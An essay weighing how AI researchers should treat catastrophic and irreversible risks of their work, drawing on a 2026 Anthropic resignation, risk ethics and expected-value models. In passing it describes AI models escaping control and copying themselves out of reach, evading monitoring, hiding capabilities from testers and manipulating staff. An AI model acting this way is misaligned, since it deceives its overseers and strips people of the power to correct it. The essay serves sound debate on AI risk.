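# How AI researchers should weigh catastrophic and irreversible consequences of their own work

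## The question and the terms used to argue it

Researchers who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide how much weight to give the possibility that their own work will lead to an irreversible catastrophe. The worry is old within the field. Nick Bostrom advanced it in a 2014 book, and in 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’*. All three companies are frontier developers, meaning that they train the most capable AI models of their time. In September 2026 the worry reached a much wider public.

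On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then, for a few months, at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, in posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* He said both were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

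Within a day Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. At Anthropic, Hubinger leads alignment science, which is research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He called the risk from present models low, but he worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until humans can no longer control the result. He had made much the same distinction a year earlier in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posted under his username, evhub (2025), where he described most current language models as "pretty well aligned" and said he was very worried about later ones.

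Coxon's charge was narrower than the headlines suggested. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also denied that private companies should be making this decision alone. According to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, Anthropic responded that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. That response addresses his complaint about adequacy but not his complaint about who decides.

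Coxon himself posed the question that most readers took away: "if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?" The companies say that they can manage the risks, and many of the people involved regard superintelligence as inevitable, as Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* reports. These reasons may explain why people continue the work, but they don't settle whether they should. The harder question is how a person with Hubinger's beliefs, or a company that employs such people, ought to weigh those beliefs when deciding what to build.

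Anthropic has since put a version of this belief in its prospectus, the document it had to file before selling shares to the public. It warns there of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter observes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so the warning need not imply any particular probability. The share offering went ahead in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

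Some commentators doubt that the beliefs deserve so much attention. The Washington Post argued in an editorial, quoted in The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*, that the people closest to AI have no "special knowledge" of machines that do not yet exist. The investor David Sacks has called Anthropic's warnings part of an agenda to burden smaller competitors with regulation. These objections concern how far to trust the estimates and the motives for publishing them, but a researcher who sincerely holds such an estimate still has to decide what to do about it.

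### Catastrophe, probability and two kinds of research

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Hindustan Times describes a loss of control that some researchers fear, in which people survive but gradually cede control to machines until they can no longer define, or even understand, their own destiny. A cyberattack that brought down power grids and financial systems could kill many people, but it would not meet the definition if societies recovered.

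*Irreversible harm* is harm that no later decision can undo or compensate for. A company that sells a faulty chatbot can withdraw it and refund the customers, but it cannot retrieve a model that has copied itself to machines the company cannot reach. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who now sits on the board of its foundation, has warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The loss would be irreversible because the people who might correct the mistake would no longer have the power to do so. Compensation can fail even without a loss of control. According to Nolan, Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

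*Expected value* is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A case from *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) illustrates expected value. A taxi driver, annoyed at a bridge that has begun to lift, offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% probability of a crash that kills everyone in the car. If value consists in minutes of life and each passenger has forty years left, or about 21 million minutes, the jump brings each of them an expected gain of 0.99 × 5, or 4.95 minutes, and an expected loss of 0.01 × 21 million, or 210,000 minutes, which is nearly five months. By this calculation, the passengers should refuse the offer, but they should accept it if the probability of a crash falls below roughly one in four million.

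A person's *p(doom)* is their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Nolan puts the figure for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at between 10% and 25%, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* puts the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's at 10% to 20%. Such estimates are often not comparable. Hubinger's is for the death of all humans within ten years. Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes other than extinction. Christiano has put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50%, assuming that people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, according to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. A p(doom) is therefore hard to interpret unless the person giving it specifies the event, the period and what they assume people will do in the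 meantime.

*Capabilities research* makes AI systems able to do more, and *safety research* aims to make them less likely to cause serious harm. Coxon's work on pretraining is capabilities research. Hubinger's team does safety research, looking for ways in which Anthropic's own alignment techniques could fail. The two categories can overlap. Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers use it to align models, but it was also a key technique in making ChatGPT possible. A researcher who does only safety work therefore still faces the question of what that work makes possible.

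### One training run, considered in two ways

Coxon closed his posts by asking researchers whether they wanted to start a superintelligent "RL run" without a rigorous understanding of the system's mind. RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. This report uses a plainer version of his question, in which a team at a frontier developer has the computing power for a training run that should produce its most capable model so far, and someone has to decide whether to approve it.

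*Ethical deliberation* is about what the team owes to others, including whether it may impose a risk on them at all. The team would ask who would suffer if the run went wrong, whether those people have agreed or could agree to the risk, and what entitles the company to decide for them. In Häggström's taxi, the driver at least asks the passengers, and their refusal settles the matter. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill will never hear of the training run, so they cannot refuse it. Coxon raised an ethical objection of this kind when he said that such a gamble should not start from "a private company's Slack". He was objecting to the company's authority to decide, and his objection would still hold if the odds of disaster were half what he believes them to be. By November he was telling the news agency AFP that slowing the companies down had become a political problem rather than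 a technical one.

(Ethical deliberation in this sense is not the same thing as "AI ethics". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson once took "AI ethics" and "AI safety" for near synonyms, then discovered that they name two communities on very bad terms. A safety researcher who asks what they owe to the public is deliberating ethically, whichever community they belong to.)

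Ethical deliberation does not measure the danger. Nearly every activity imposes some risk on strangers. A delivery company that runs enough vans for enough years will eventually kill a pedestrian, yet few people conclude that deliveries are wrong. Two members of the team might agree that they may not gamble with other people's lives but disagree about whether this run is a gamble. They cannot work out from their principles which tests to perform first or what result should make them stop.

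In *practical risk reasoning*, researchers estimate how likely and how bad an outcome is, compare the result with a limit, and act on the comparison. The *risk limit* is the highest probability of a stated harm at which an activity may go ahead. Suppose the team is worried that the new model will escape the company's control and that nobody will be able to contain it. The team estimates a one in 100 chance that the model will attempt an escape, a one in 10 chance that monitoring would miss the attempt, and a one in 100 chance that an undetected escape would be impossible to contain. Multiplying these gives one in 100,000. If the limit is one in a million, the risk is ten times too high. The team must then postpone the run or reduce one of the factors, for instance by improving its monitoring until it would miss only one attempt in 100.

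Those numbers are invented, but developers do carry out similar analyses. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 works through three threat models, or accounts of how a catastrophe might happen: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the treatment of misalignment as the most formal of the three. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says that Anthropic used the report to raise its broad estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic did not plan to release its stronger internal model, though it was not slowing development broadly. Ratings like these can inform a decision, but they cannot settle one until someone has specified what rating would be too high.

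The calculation also leaves open where the limit of one in a million came from, whether the company's profits may count in favour of a risk that falls on other people, and what counts as a single activity. If each of twenty independent training runs carries a 0.5% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster across the series is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. A company that checks each run against a limit of 1% will approve all twenty. Hubinger's worry is slightly different, since he expects later systems to be more dangerous than present ones, but it raises a similar problem for the method. A reviewer who assesses only the current model can correctly judge its risk to be low and still overlook the risk from later models in the series.

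### Replacing ethical deliberation and reframing it

People who want AI researchers to think more like engineers may be making either of two claims. The first is that practical risk reasoning should replace ethical deliberation, so that researchers no longer ask what they owe to strangers, only how likely the harm is and whether that likelihood exceeds the limit. The second is that researchers should use risk reasoning to deliberate about ethics, with moral judgement setting the limits and analysis supplying the estimates.

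Replacement has merit as advice for daily work. An airline pilot goes through a checklist before takeoff instead of reflecting on the passengers' rights, and the passengers are probably safer for it. A researcher who deliberates afresh before every run, with a salary and a career at stake, may well reach the convenient answer each time. But the pilot can leave ethics aside only because other people have already decided how much danger an airline may expose its passengers to.

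Replacement looks incomplete as an account of what justifies the decision, because a probability alone does not determine whether a risk is acceptable. Axios notes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. This describes what people accept. Concluding that an AI company must meet the same standard requires a further moral premise, for example that the company owes the public at least as much protection as an airline owes its passengers. A defender of replacement can adopt aviation's limit and decline to discuss it, but they then also adopt the earlier moral judgement behind that limit. They still have to show that this judgement suits a harm that would reach people who, unlike airline passengers, did not choose to take the risk.

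The two claims also have different implications when the team cannot credibly estimate the chance that its model will attempt an escape. If risk reasoning has replaced ethics, the team has to guess, because otherwise it has nothing to compare with the limit. If moral judgement sets the terms, those terms can include a burden of proof, and may bar the team from starting a run unless it can show that the run falls within the limit.

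Reframing has its own difficulty, because some moral concerns cannot be expressed as a limit on probability. If a private company lacks the authority to take a risk on everyone's behalf, reducing the risk does not obviously give it that authority. Someone who thinks that nobody may impose any chance of extinction without consent would have to set the limit at zero, and no team could ever show that a run met it. The natural reply is to have moral judgement set the limit and also determine who must approve a run and whom they must consult. Analysis would still have a role, but it would settle less of the question.

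There are four main competing views on how a researcher should decide. The first is that researchers have a moral duty not to expose others to certain risks, whatever the expected benefits. The second is that they should choose the course with the highest expected value, counting the benefits people lose through delay as well as the lives put at risk. The third is based on self-preservation: an existential catastrophe would kill the researchers and their families too, so they have enough reason to avoid it without settling any moral question. The fourth is that AI research should meet the kind of risk limits that engineers apply to reactors and aircraft.

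Only the appeal to self-preservation is meant to avoid ethics altogether. The expected-value view is a moral theory, even though its arithmetic resembles a risk analysis, because anyone who uses it has to decide whose good counts and how much. The engineering view can be either a replacement for ethics or a moral theory, depending on whether its defenders treat the limits as given or accept that they have to justify them to the people at risk.

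## The view that moral duties limit the risks researchers may take

People who believe in moral limits on risk hold that each person has a claim against being put in danger, and that a benefit to someone else doesn't cancel it. They therefore reject the way an expected-value calculation adds up everyone's gains and losses regardless of whose they are, since a large enough benefit to one person could then always justify endangering another.

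In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) describes a case in which maximising expected value can conflict with moral duties. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and only one repairman can stop it. He would face a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just after finishing the job. The factory could instead release the gas outdoors, which would expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a 0.1% chance of death. Sending the repairman would cause 0.9 deaths on average and releasing the gas would cause ten, so sending him has the better expected value. Hansson argues that a rational decision-maker may still refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair to him and would infringe his rights.

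This is a hard case for Hansson's side, since respecting one man's rights leads to about nine more deaths on average. The AI case looks easier, because a company that trains a new model is not usually containing an emergency, and its owners and staff stand to profit. Hansson remarks that it makes a moral difference whether people risk their own lives or somebody else's to earn a fortune. Researchers with shares in a frontier developer risk their own lives and other people's.

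### From the taxi to the AI model

The mathematician Olle Häggström gives the fullest argument of this kind about AI. He starts from the taxi driver at the opening bridge, whose offer he expects any sane passenger to decline. He then turns to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. Both men hope for something benign, and both accept a chance of an outcome that is far worse than the hoped-for one is good. Häggström finds three differences between them, and argues that each gives Altman a stronger obligation to hold back than the driver has:

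- The passengers know the odds of a crash, whereas nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model.
- The stakes are vastly greater. GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, but a rogue AI could kill eight billion people instead of four.
- The driver asks the people he may kill. Altman has asked few or none of them.

The second difference is the least secure, because it favours restraint only if the possible loss has grown by more than the possible gain. That is surely true of an improved chatbot. But suppose a later system would either kill everyone or give each person ten more healthy years on top of the forty they already expect. On average, people would then gain years of life at any probability of death below 20%. For systems like that, Häggström's case has to rest more on the lack of permission than on the size of the stakes.

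Häggström next asks what probability of catastrophe anyone could tolerate. If a release had a one in a million chance of killing everyone, it would kill 8,000 people on average. He takes that figure seriously but doesn't conclude from it that the release is forbidden, because philosophers still dispute reasoning that multiplies tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He says only that his own limit, which Scott Aaronson would call his "Faust parameter", is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. To those who dispute that estimate, he replies that developers bear the burden of showing that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

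Häggström doesn't think testing can meet this burden. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, and a sufficiently capable model may hide its abilities from the testers. Testing also exposes staff to a model that might manipulate them. He concludes that it is "morally impermissible" for the leading companies to keep building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it will not kill everyone.

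The burden of proof supports this conclusion better than the double-digit estimate does. A developer can reject the estimate by agreeing with Hubinger, who calls the risk from present models low. Rejecting the burden of proof is harder, because the developer would have to say that a company may endanger people until somebody else proves the danger serious. Even a reader who told Häggström online that they would accept a 1% risk of extinction agreed that placing the burden on the companies was reasonable. But if no finite amount of testing is enough, a developer can't meet this burden by testing more. Häggström says no better method is available yet, so for now his argument amounts to a ban, whatever a company's tests find.

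Häggström argues that companies cannot justify their releases by pointing out that they have turned out well so far, and cites a precedent from 1945. Before the first nuclear test, physicists examined whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge did not know it then. Hansson makes the same point with an engineer who sends a heavy load over a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. Even if the bridge holds, few people would say that she acted rightly.

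### Who could consent

Medicine has the best-developed practice of asking people's permission before putting them at risk. During the twentieth century, informed consent replaced the assumption that the doctor knows best, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, made a research subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Today a surgeon explains an operation and its dangers to the patient, and must accept a refusal even if it seems foolish.

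*Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) describes proposals to use informed consent to legitimise technological risks. This would be difficult for AI because a surgeon typically needs only one person's agreement, while an AI company would need the agreement of eight billion people. If each of them could refuse, one refusal would stop the project. The same rule would stop most other technology too. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates", in which you could forbid your neighbours to drive in your town and they could forbid you to heat your house with coal.

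Hansson also thinks that a weaker procedure should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (quoted by Häggström). Suppose a company consults 10,000 people about a training run, 400 object, and the run goes ahead. The company has held a consultation, perhaps a good one, but the 400 are in the position of patients who refused an operation and were operated on anyway.

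One could instead ask what people would agree to under fair conditions. Hansson doubts that this helps, because reasonable people follow different rules when they face uncertainty. Häggström and one of his readers, for example, disagreed so sharply that no single hypothetical agreement could reflect both their views. The reader thought a 99% chance of good lives lasting a thousand years was well worth a 1% chance of extinction, and would have seriously considered a 20% chance of extinction. Häggström thought most people would find this crazy.

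Häggström's own substitute is democratic approval, which requires elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaign and voters who understand it. He sees neither at present. He thinks the companies would need such approval even if nobody feared extinction, since success would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society. The reader objected that people have made most of history's decisions without a vote, and that a referendum on AI might not produce the result Häggström wants.

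The first objection is weak, because a long record of not asking for people's consent doesn't show that it wasn't required. The second reveals a disagreement among people who believe in moral limits. If a well-informed public voted for the gamble, those who object only to a private company making the decision would have to drop their objection, but those who think a majority may not risk the lives of a minority would still object. American voters also cannot approve a risk on behalf of people in Brazil. Häggström wants binding international agreements to come after American regulation. Such agreements would give more people a say, though no individual would have a veto.

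### Risk as a fair exchange

As an alternative to requiring consent, Hansson starts from a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk and asks what could override it. He rejects the rule that total benefits must exceed total risks, because it lets a factory endanger its neighbours for the profit of people far away. He also rejects the rule that each risk must benefit the person exposed to it. Strangers' driving endangers you without benefiting you, so that rule would end all car traffic.

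Hansson avoids this problem by looking at the whole pattern of risks that people impose on one another. If everyone may drive, each person accepts some danger from other drivers and gains the freedom to drive. The exchange can also be indirect. You may live near a factory whose product you never use, while someone elsewhere bears a similar risk from a factory whose product you do use. Hansson adds a condition of justice, since a society could give the dangerous jobs to a lower class that gains barely anything from the arrangement. His final rule lets people expose someone to a risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits that person.

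Under Hansson's rule, a developer who exposes a particular person to risk, say a farmer in Malawi, has to show that she gains from the arrangement and gets a fair share of what it produces. Showing that a training run is good for the world on balance isn't enough because, unlike in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, other people's gains can't make up for her losses. A company that spread cheap medicines across the world at a very small risk might meet this standard, so the rule doesn't prohibit AI research as such. To apply it, someone still has to estimate the farmer's risks and benefits.

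Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, offers a practical way to start. He sorts people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or decide about it, and then looks for troubling combinations of these roles. An executive at a frontier developer has all three roles, while a farmer is exposed, may or may not benefit, and has no say in the decision.

An existential catastrophe is harder to fit into an exchange of this kind. People can tolerate the danger from one another's cars because the benefits continue and most people live to enjoy them. Extinction would end the exchange for everyone at once. Hansson sees a similar limit to expected value. He argues that minimising expected deaths is a sensible policy for road safety because luck evens out over thousands of accidents, but that no number of other decisions could offset a nuclear war. The same problem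 weakens his own rule here, since no later benefit could compensate the farmer if the run killed her and everyone she knew.

### Jonas and Anders on what calculation can miss

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, thought that modern technology needed a new ethics because its effects could reach the whole earth and later generations. As Theis (2019) puts it in *The Ethics of Responsibility*, people should act so that the effects are compatible with the permanence of "true life" on earth. Jonas concluded that no one may gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole" (quoted in *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books). Because this prohibition covers humanity's essence as well as its existence, a permanent loss of control over AI could violate it even if nobody died.

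Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, also argues that the bad forecast should take priority over the good one, an idea that helped lead to the precautionary principle. Suppose one forecast is that a new system will cure most diseases, another is that it will escape human control, and the evidence doesn't favor either. Jonas would have the team act on the second. He rejected the assumption that people must improve human life whatever the consequences. A good reason to agree with him is that a society that passes up a cure now can still look for it later, but it can't recover from extinction.

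The prohibition gives less guidance if refusing to build AI is also dangerous. Aaronson tolerates some risk of extinction from AI partly because so much else threatens humanity and AI might help against it. Häggström's reader saw a very high risk that, without superintelligence, humanity would die out within a thousand years or end up in a dictatorship. If they are right, researchers gamble with humanity's existence either way. But a danger spread over a thousand years leaves time to make the technology safer first, and the reader accepted that one should generally postpone a risky operation until it is safe, so Jonas's rule still favours waiting when weighed against that danger.

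Theis notes that Jonas based his principle on metaphysics, specifically on an account of why human beings should exist. An AI researcher can accept the prohibition without settling that question. Häggström now regards arguments about distant generations as an impractical detour, since the people AI might kill are already alive.

Günther Anders, who wrote about the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, was more concerned with the people doing the calculating. In Dissent (1956) he argued that "all men are mortal" had given way to a new proposition, that mankind as a whole can be exterminated. In a passage quoted by Dawsey (2026), he wrote that people could make such bombs but could not sufficiently imagine the consequences. They could bomb hundreds of thousands of people but not mourn them. Anders called this the "Promethean gap". According to Compact's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of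 the World*, he thought it drove people to "cold calculation" about mass death because their minds could take in one killing but not 100,000.

A September 2026 essay in Prospect applies the idea to Coxon's resignation. It argues that loss of control over AI remains abstract because nobody has experienced it, while the people accelerating AI imagine cured diseases and life beyond Earth in detail. A researcher who weighs the two may therefore start out biased towards the benefits.

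None of this shows that any particular calculation is wrong. Anders's argument could even support calculation, since people can distinguish a thousand deaths from eight billion far better by arithmetic than by feeling. His account is more convincing as an explanation of how someone can sincerely put the chance of extinction above 10% and return to work the next morning. According to The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024), his remedy was to "have the courage to be afraid" and to force oneself to feel a fear that matches the size of the danger. But a researcher needs some estimate of the danger to know how much fear would match it, so Anders's advice can't replace risk analysis.

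### Whether a threshold rescues the view

A rule against imposing any risk would forbid almost everything. Häggström observes that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, and recalls that wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to a world war. In *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, the philosopher Martin Smith gives the example of a man making toast, who has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills his neighbour, yet nobody thinks the neighbour has a right to stop him.

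The obvious fix is to say that people have a right only against risks above a certain probability. Hansson reports an objection from Robert Nozick, a prominent defender of strict individual rights. A theory under which even stealing a penny is wrong sets no minimum size for a harm, so it has no obvious basis for setting a minimum probability either. The threshold would have to come from outside the theory, and a critic could then say that the moral duty has become no different from a risk limit.

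Smith shows that a probability threshold also gives the wrong answer in some cases. In one example, a man picks at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. He spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The stranger's risk of being shot is one in 600,000. If the threshold is one in 500,000, the man has violated no right, yet a bystander could justifiably use force to stop him. A threshold for individual risk also fails to distinguish separate risks to many people from a single risk to all of them. If everyone on earth faces an independent one in a million risk of death, about 8,000 people will probably die. If there is instead a one in a million risk of extinction, most likely nobody will die, but everybody might.

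Another repair keeps the right against all risk but allows good enough reasons to override it. Smith objects that this makes rights very weak, if wanting toast is enough to outweigh one. In *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), Holm examines a version in which anyone who infringes the right owes compensation. That may work for a factory and its neighbours, but after an existential catastrophe nobody could pay and perhaps nobody would be left to receive the money. A developer would therefore have to compensate people in advance for exposing them to the risk.

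Smith's own answer is to measure risk in a second way, by how much explanation a harm would need. If the toast killed the neighbour, people would look for an explanation, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. If the man with the revolver killed the stranger, the death would need no special explanation, however many guns he had to choose from. Smith proposes that people have a right against actions of which their death would be a normal result in this sense. The proposal still has a threshold, but it depends on the need for explanation rather than on probability.

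Smith's test would condemn some AI work and permit the rest. Häggström regards extinction as the default outcome if companies build superintelligence in the near future. If he is right, a catastrophe would need no special explanation, and a low official estimate of the risk would not excuse the company. A developer would reply that several safeguards would have to fail first, as in an air crash. Smith suggests that the right may rest on responsibility, and that people are less responsible for a harm that comes about only through independent factors outside their awareness and control. Faulty wiring is such a factor for the man with the toaster. A model's dangerous goals would be harder to describe that way, because the developer's own training would have produced them. The test won't end the disagreement, because people who dispute the odds of catastrophe will often also dispute what counts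 as a normal result.

Defenders can also accept a probability threshold and deny that this reduces their view to reasoning about risk. They would still need estimates to tell whether a training run crosses the threshold. But once it does, its benefits no longer count in its favour, so a company cannot justify a 5% chance of extinction by promising to cure cancer. Defenders also don't have to say exactly where the threshold is, just as we can call a driver doing 150 miles an hour past a school reckless without being able to name the speed at which recklessness begins.

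The vagueness matters more when the risk is small or disputed, as it is for current models. A researcher who accepts this view and shares Hubinger's beliefs could keep studying such models if the company could show that their risk was low. But they would have to refuse to help train a superintelligence while the company had no plan for aligning it, no matter how much good the system might do.

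## The view that expected outcomes should decide

The forum essay *Existential risk as common cause* uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's distinction between honouring a value in one's own conduct and promoting it in the world. A researcher who honours human life refuses to gamble with it, while one who promotes it does whatever leaves people best off on average, even though that will sometimes be a gamble. On the promoting view, a team should go ahead with a training run if the run has a higher expected value than every alternative, including waiting.

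The best reason to decide by expected outcomes is that refusing to build something can also lead to deaths. Suppose a new model would have helped doctors cure a cancer in 2030, but a cautious company delays it and the cure arrives in 2035. Someone who believes in moral limits can rightly say that the company did not kill the patients who died in between, but those patients would have cared more about the cure than about who was responsible for their deaths.

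Häggström's one in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. On this view, if a training run with that risk would also yield a medicine that saves 20,000 people, the team should go ahead, because on average the run would save about 12,000 more people than it killed. If the chance of killing everyone were 10%, the expected deaths would rise to 800 million, and no single medicine could make up for them.

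### Counting people who do not exist yet

The figure of 8,000 leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years at its present size, with each person living for 80 years. About 100 million people would be born every year, or 100 trillion in all. A one in a million chance of extinction then means losing 100 million lives on average, about 12,500 times the original figure.

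Whether to count these people is a moral question. Total utilitarians add up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, so they count the absence of a happy life as a loss, much like the shortening of one. Other philosophers think that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and that people who never exist miss nothing, so they keep the figure at 8,000.

Nick Bostrom applied the total view to space settlement in a 2003 paper called "Astronomical Waste". He argued that if humanity could one day settle other galaxies, every second of delay loses about 10¹⁴ potential lives, according to a summary on the website Museum of Synthetic Voices. That is as many people as would live on Earth over the million years in the example above. He concluded that reducing existential risk still matters far more than developing technology quickly, and that a reduction of one percentage point would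 justify a delay of more than ten million years.

The reasoning is simple if the future lasts a billion years and each year is worth about the same. A delay of ten million years then costs 1% of the total, and so does a one-point increase in the chance of losing everything. By the same reasoning, a delay of one year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than one in a billion. (Bostrom's more recent work on when to build superintelligence starts from the interests of people now alive, and Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, worries about the attitude he finds in it.)

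Bostrom's argument supports delaying AI only if delay makes extinction less likely overall. Suppose nuclear war and pandemics together have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and a safe superintelligence would remove that danger. Waiting ten years then adds about one percentage point of extinction risk. If ten years of safety research would lower the risk from AI by only half a point, a person who cares about the next billion years should want to build sooner.

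The argument also depends on the future being good. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a reply to an essay by Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, gives reasons why preventing extinction could do more harm than good on average. If the future holds more suffering than happiness, a longer or more populous one would make the loss larger. Few people who work on AI seem to believe this, but the expected-value calculation doesn't rule it out.

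### When the arithmetic favours building

People who count only the living can reach a very different answer from Bostrom's. Suppose a 20-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. For Bostrom's purposes, 20 years is trivial and the pause is obviously worth having. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the pause saves 80 million lives on average. But about 60 million people die each year, or 1.2 billion over 20 years. If AI would have prevented more than one in fifteen of those deaths, more people would die because of the pause than it would save.

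In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) works through a fuller version of this trade-off, imagining an AI that makes people richer every year it runs but might also kill everyone. Consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, the chance of extinction in each year is *δ*, and society chooses how many years, *T*, to run the AI. After *T* years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT).

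Jones shows that society should keep going until

v(c) = g/δ

where *v(c)* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans today value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so *v(c)* is roughly 6. If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, *g/δ* is 10, and running it is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, though, another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

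How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents with γ (gamma). When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. With γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and the accumulated risk of extinction is one in three. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the risk is 4%. With γ at 3, it should stop after about two and a half years, at a risk of 2%.

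The advice is just as sensitive to the danger. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g/δ* falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up". If γ is 1, a researcher who can't tell a 1% annual risk from a 2% one therefore can't tell whether the best plan is to use AI for 40 years or not at all.

In a second version of the model, society takes the whole risk on the day it adopts the AI. Jones calculates the highest chance of extinction worth accepting if the economy would grow 2% a year without AI. He considers an AI that brings 10% growth and one that brings infinite consumption immediately. He also considers cases in which the AI halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

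| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, infinite wealth is worth only a 7.1% risk because wellbeing has a ceiling. If being dead counts as 0 and the life of an average American today counts as 6, no amount of money can raise anyone above 7. Infinite consumption therefore adds at most a seventh of the maximum, and ordinary growth would deliver half of that benefit anyway. The AI adds only the other half, which is a fourteenth of the maximum, or 7.1%, so no larger risk is worth taking.

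This ceiling does not apply to longer lives. A rich person gains little from more consumption but a great deal from another hundred years of life. As Jones puts it, reductions in mortality are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both concern how long people live. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, doubling life expectancy raises the acceptable risk of extinction from 4.9% to 29%.

Jones finds that caring more about the distant future can make a planner more or less careful, depending on whether the AI lengthens lives. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if the AI leaves lifespans unchanged. If the AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would benefit from the longer lives too. In a simpler example from Jones, the same number of people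 are born each year and each of them lives twice as long, so the world eventually holds twice as many people. A utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to bring that about.

These results depend heavily on the choice being now or never. Jones notes that it may be best to delay an AI until its risk can fall no further, but his formulas leave this out. Including the option to delay changes the advice. With γ at 2, infinite consumption and longer lives, a planner with only one chance would accept a 30% risk. Waiting five years loses about 3% of the value of a successful start today. If the risk today is 10% and five years of safety research would reduce it to 7%, the planner should wait, even though 10% is well within Jones's limit.

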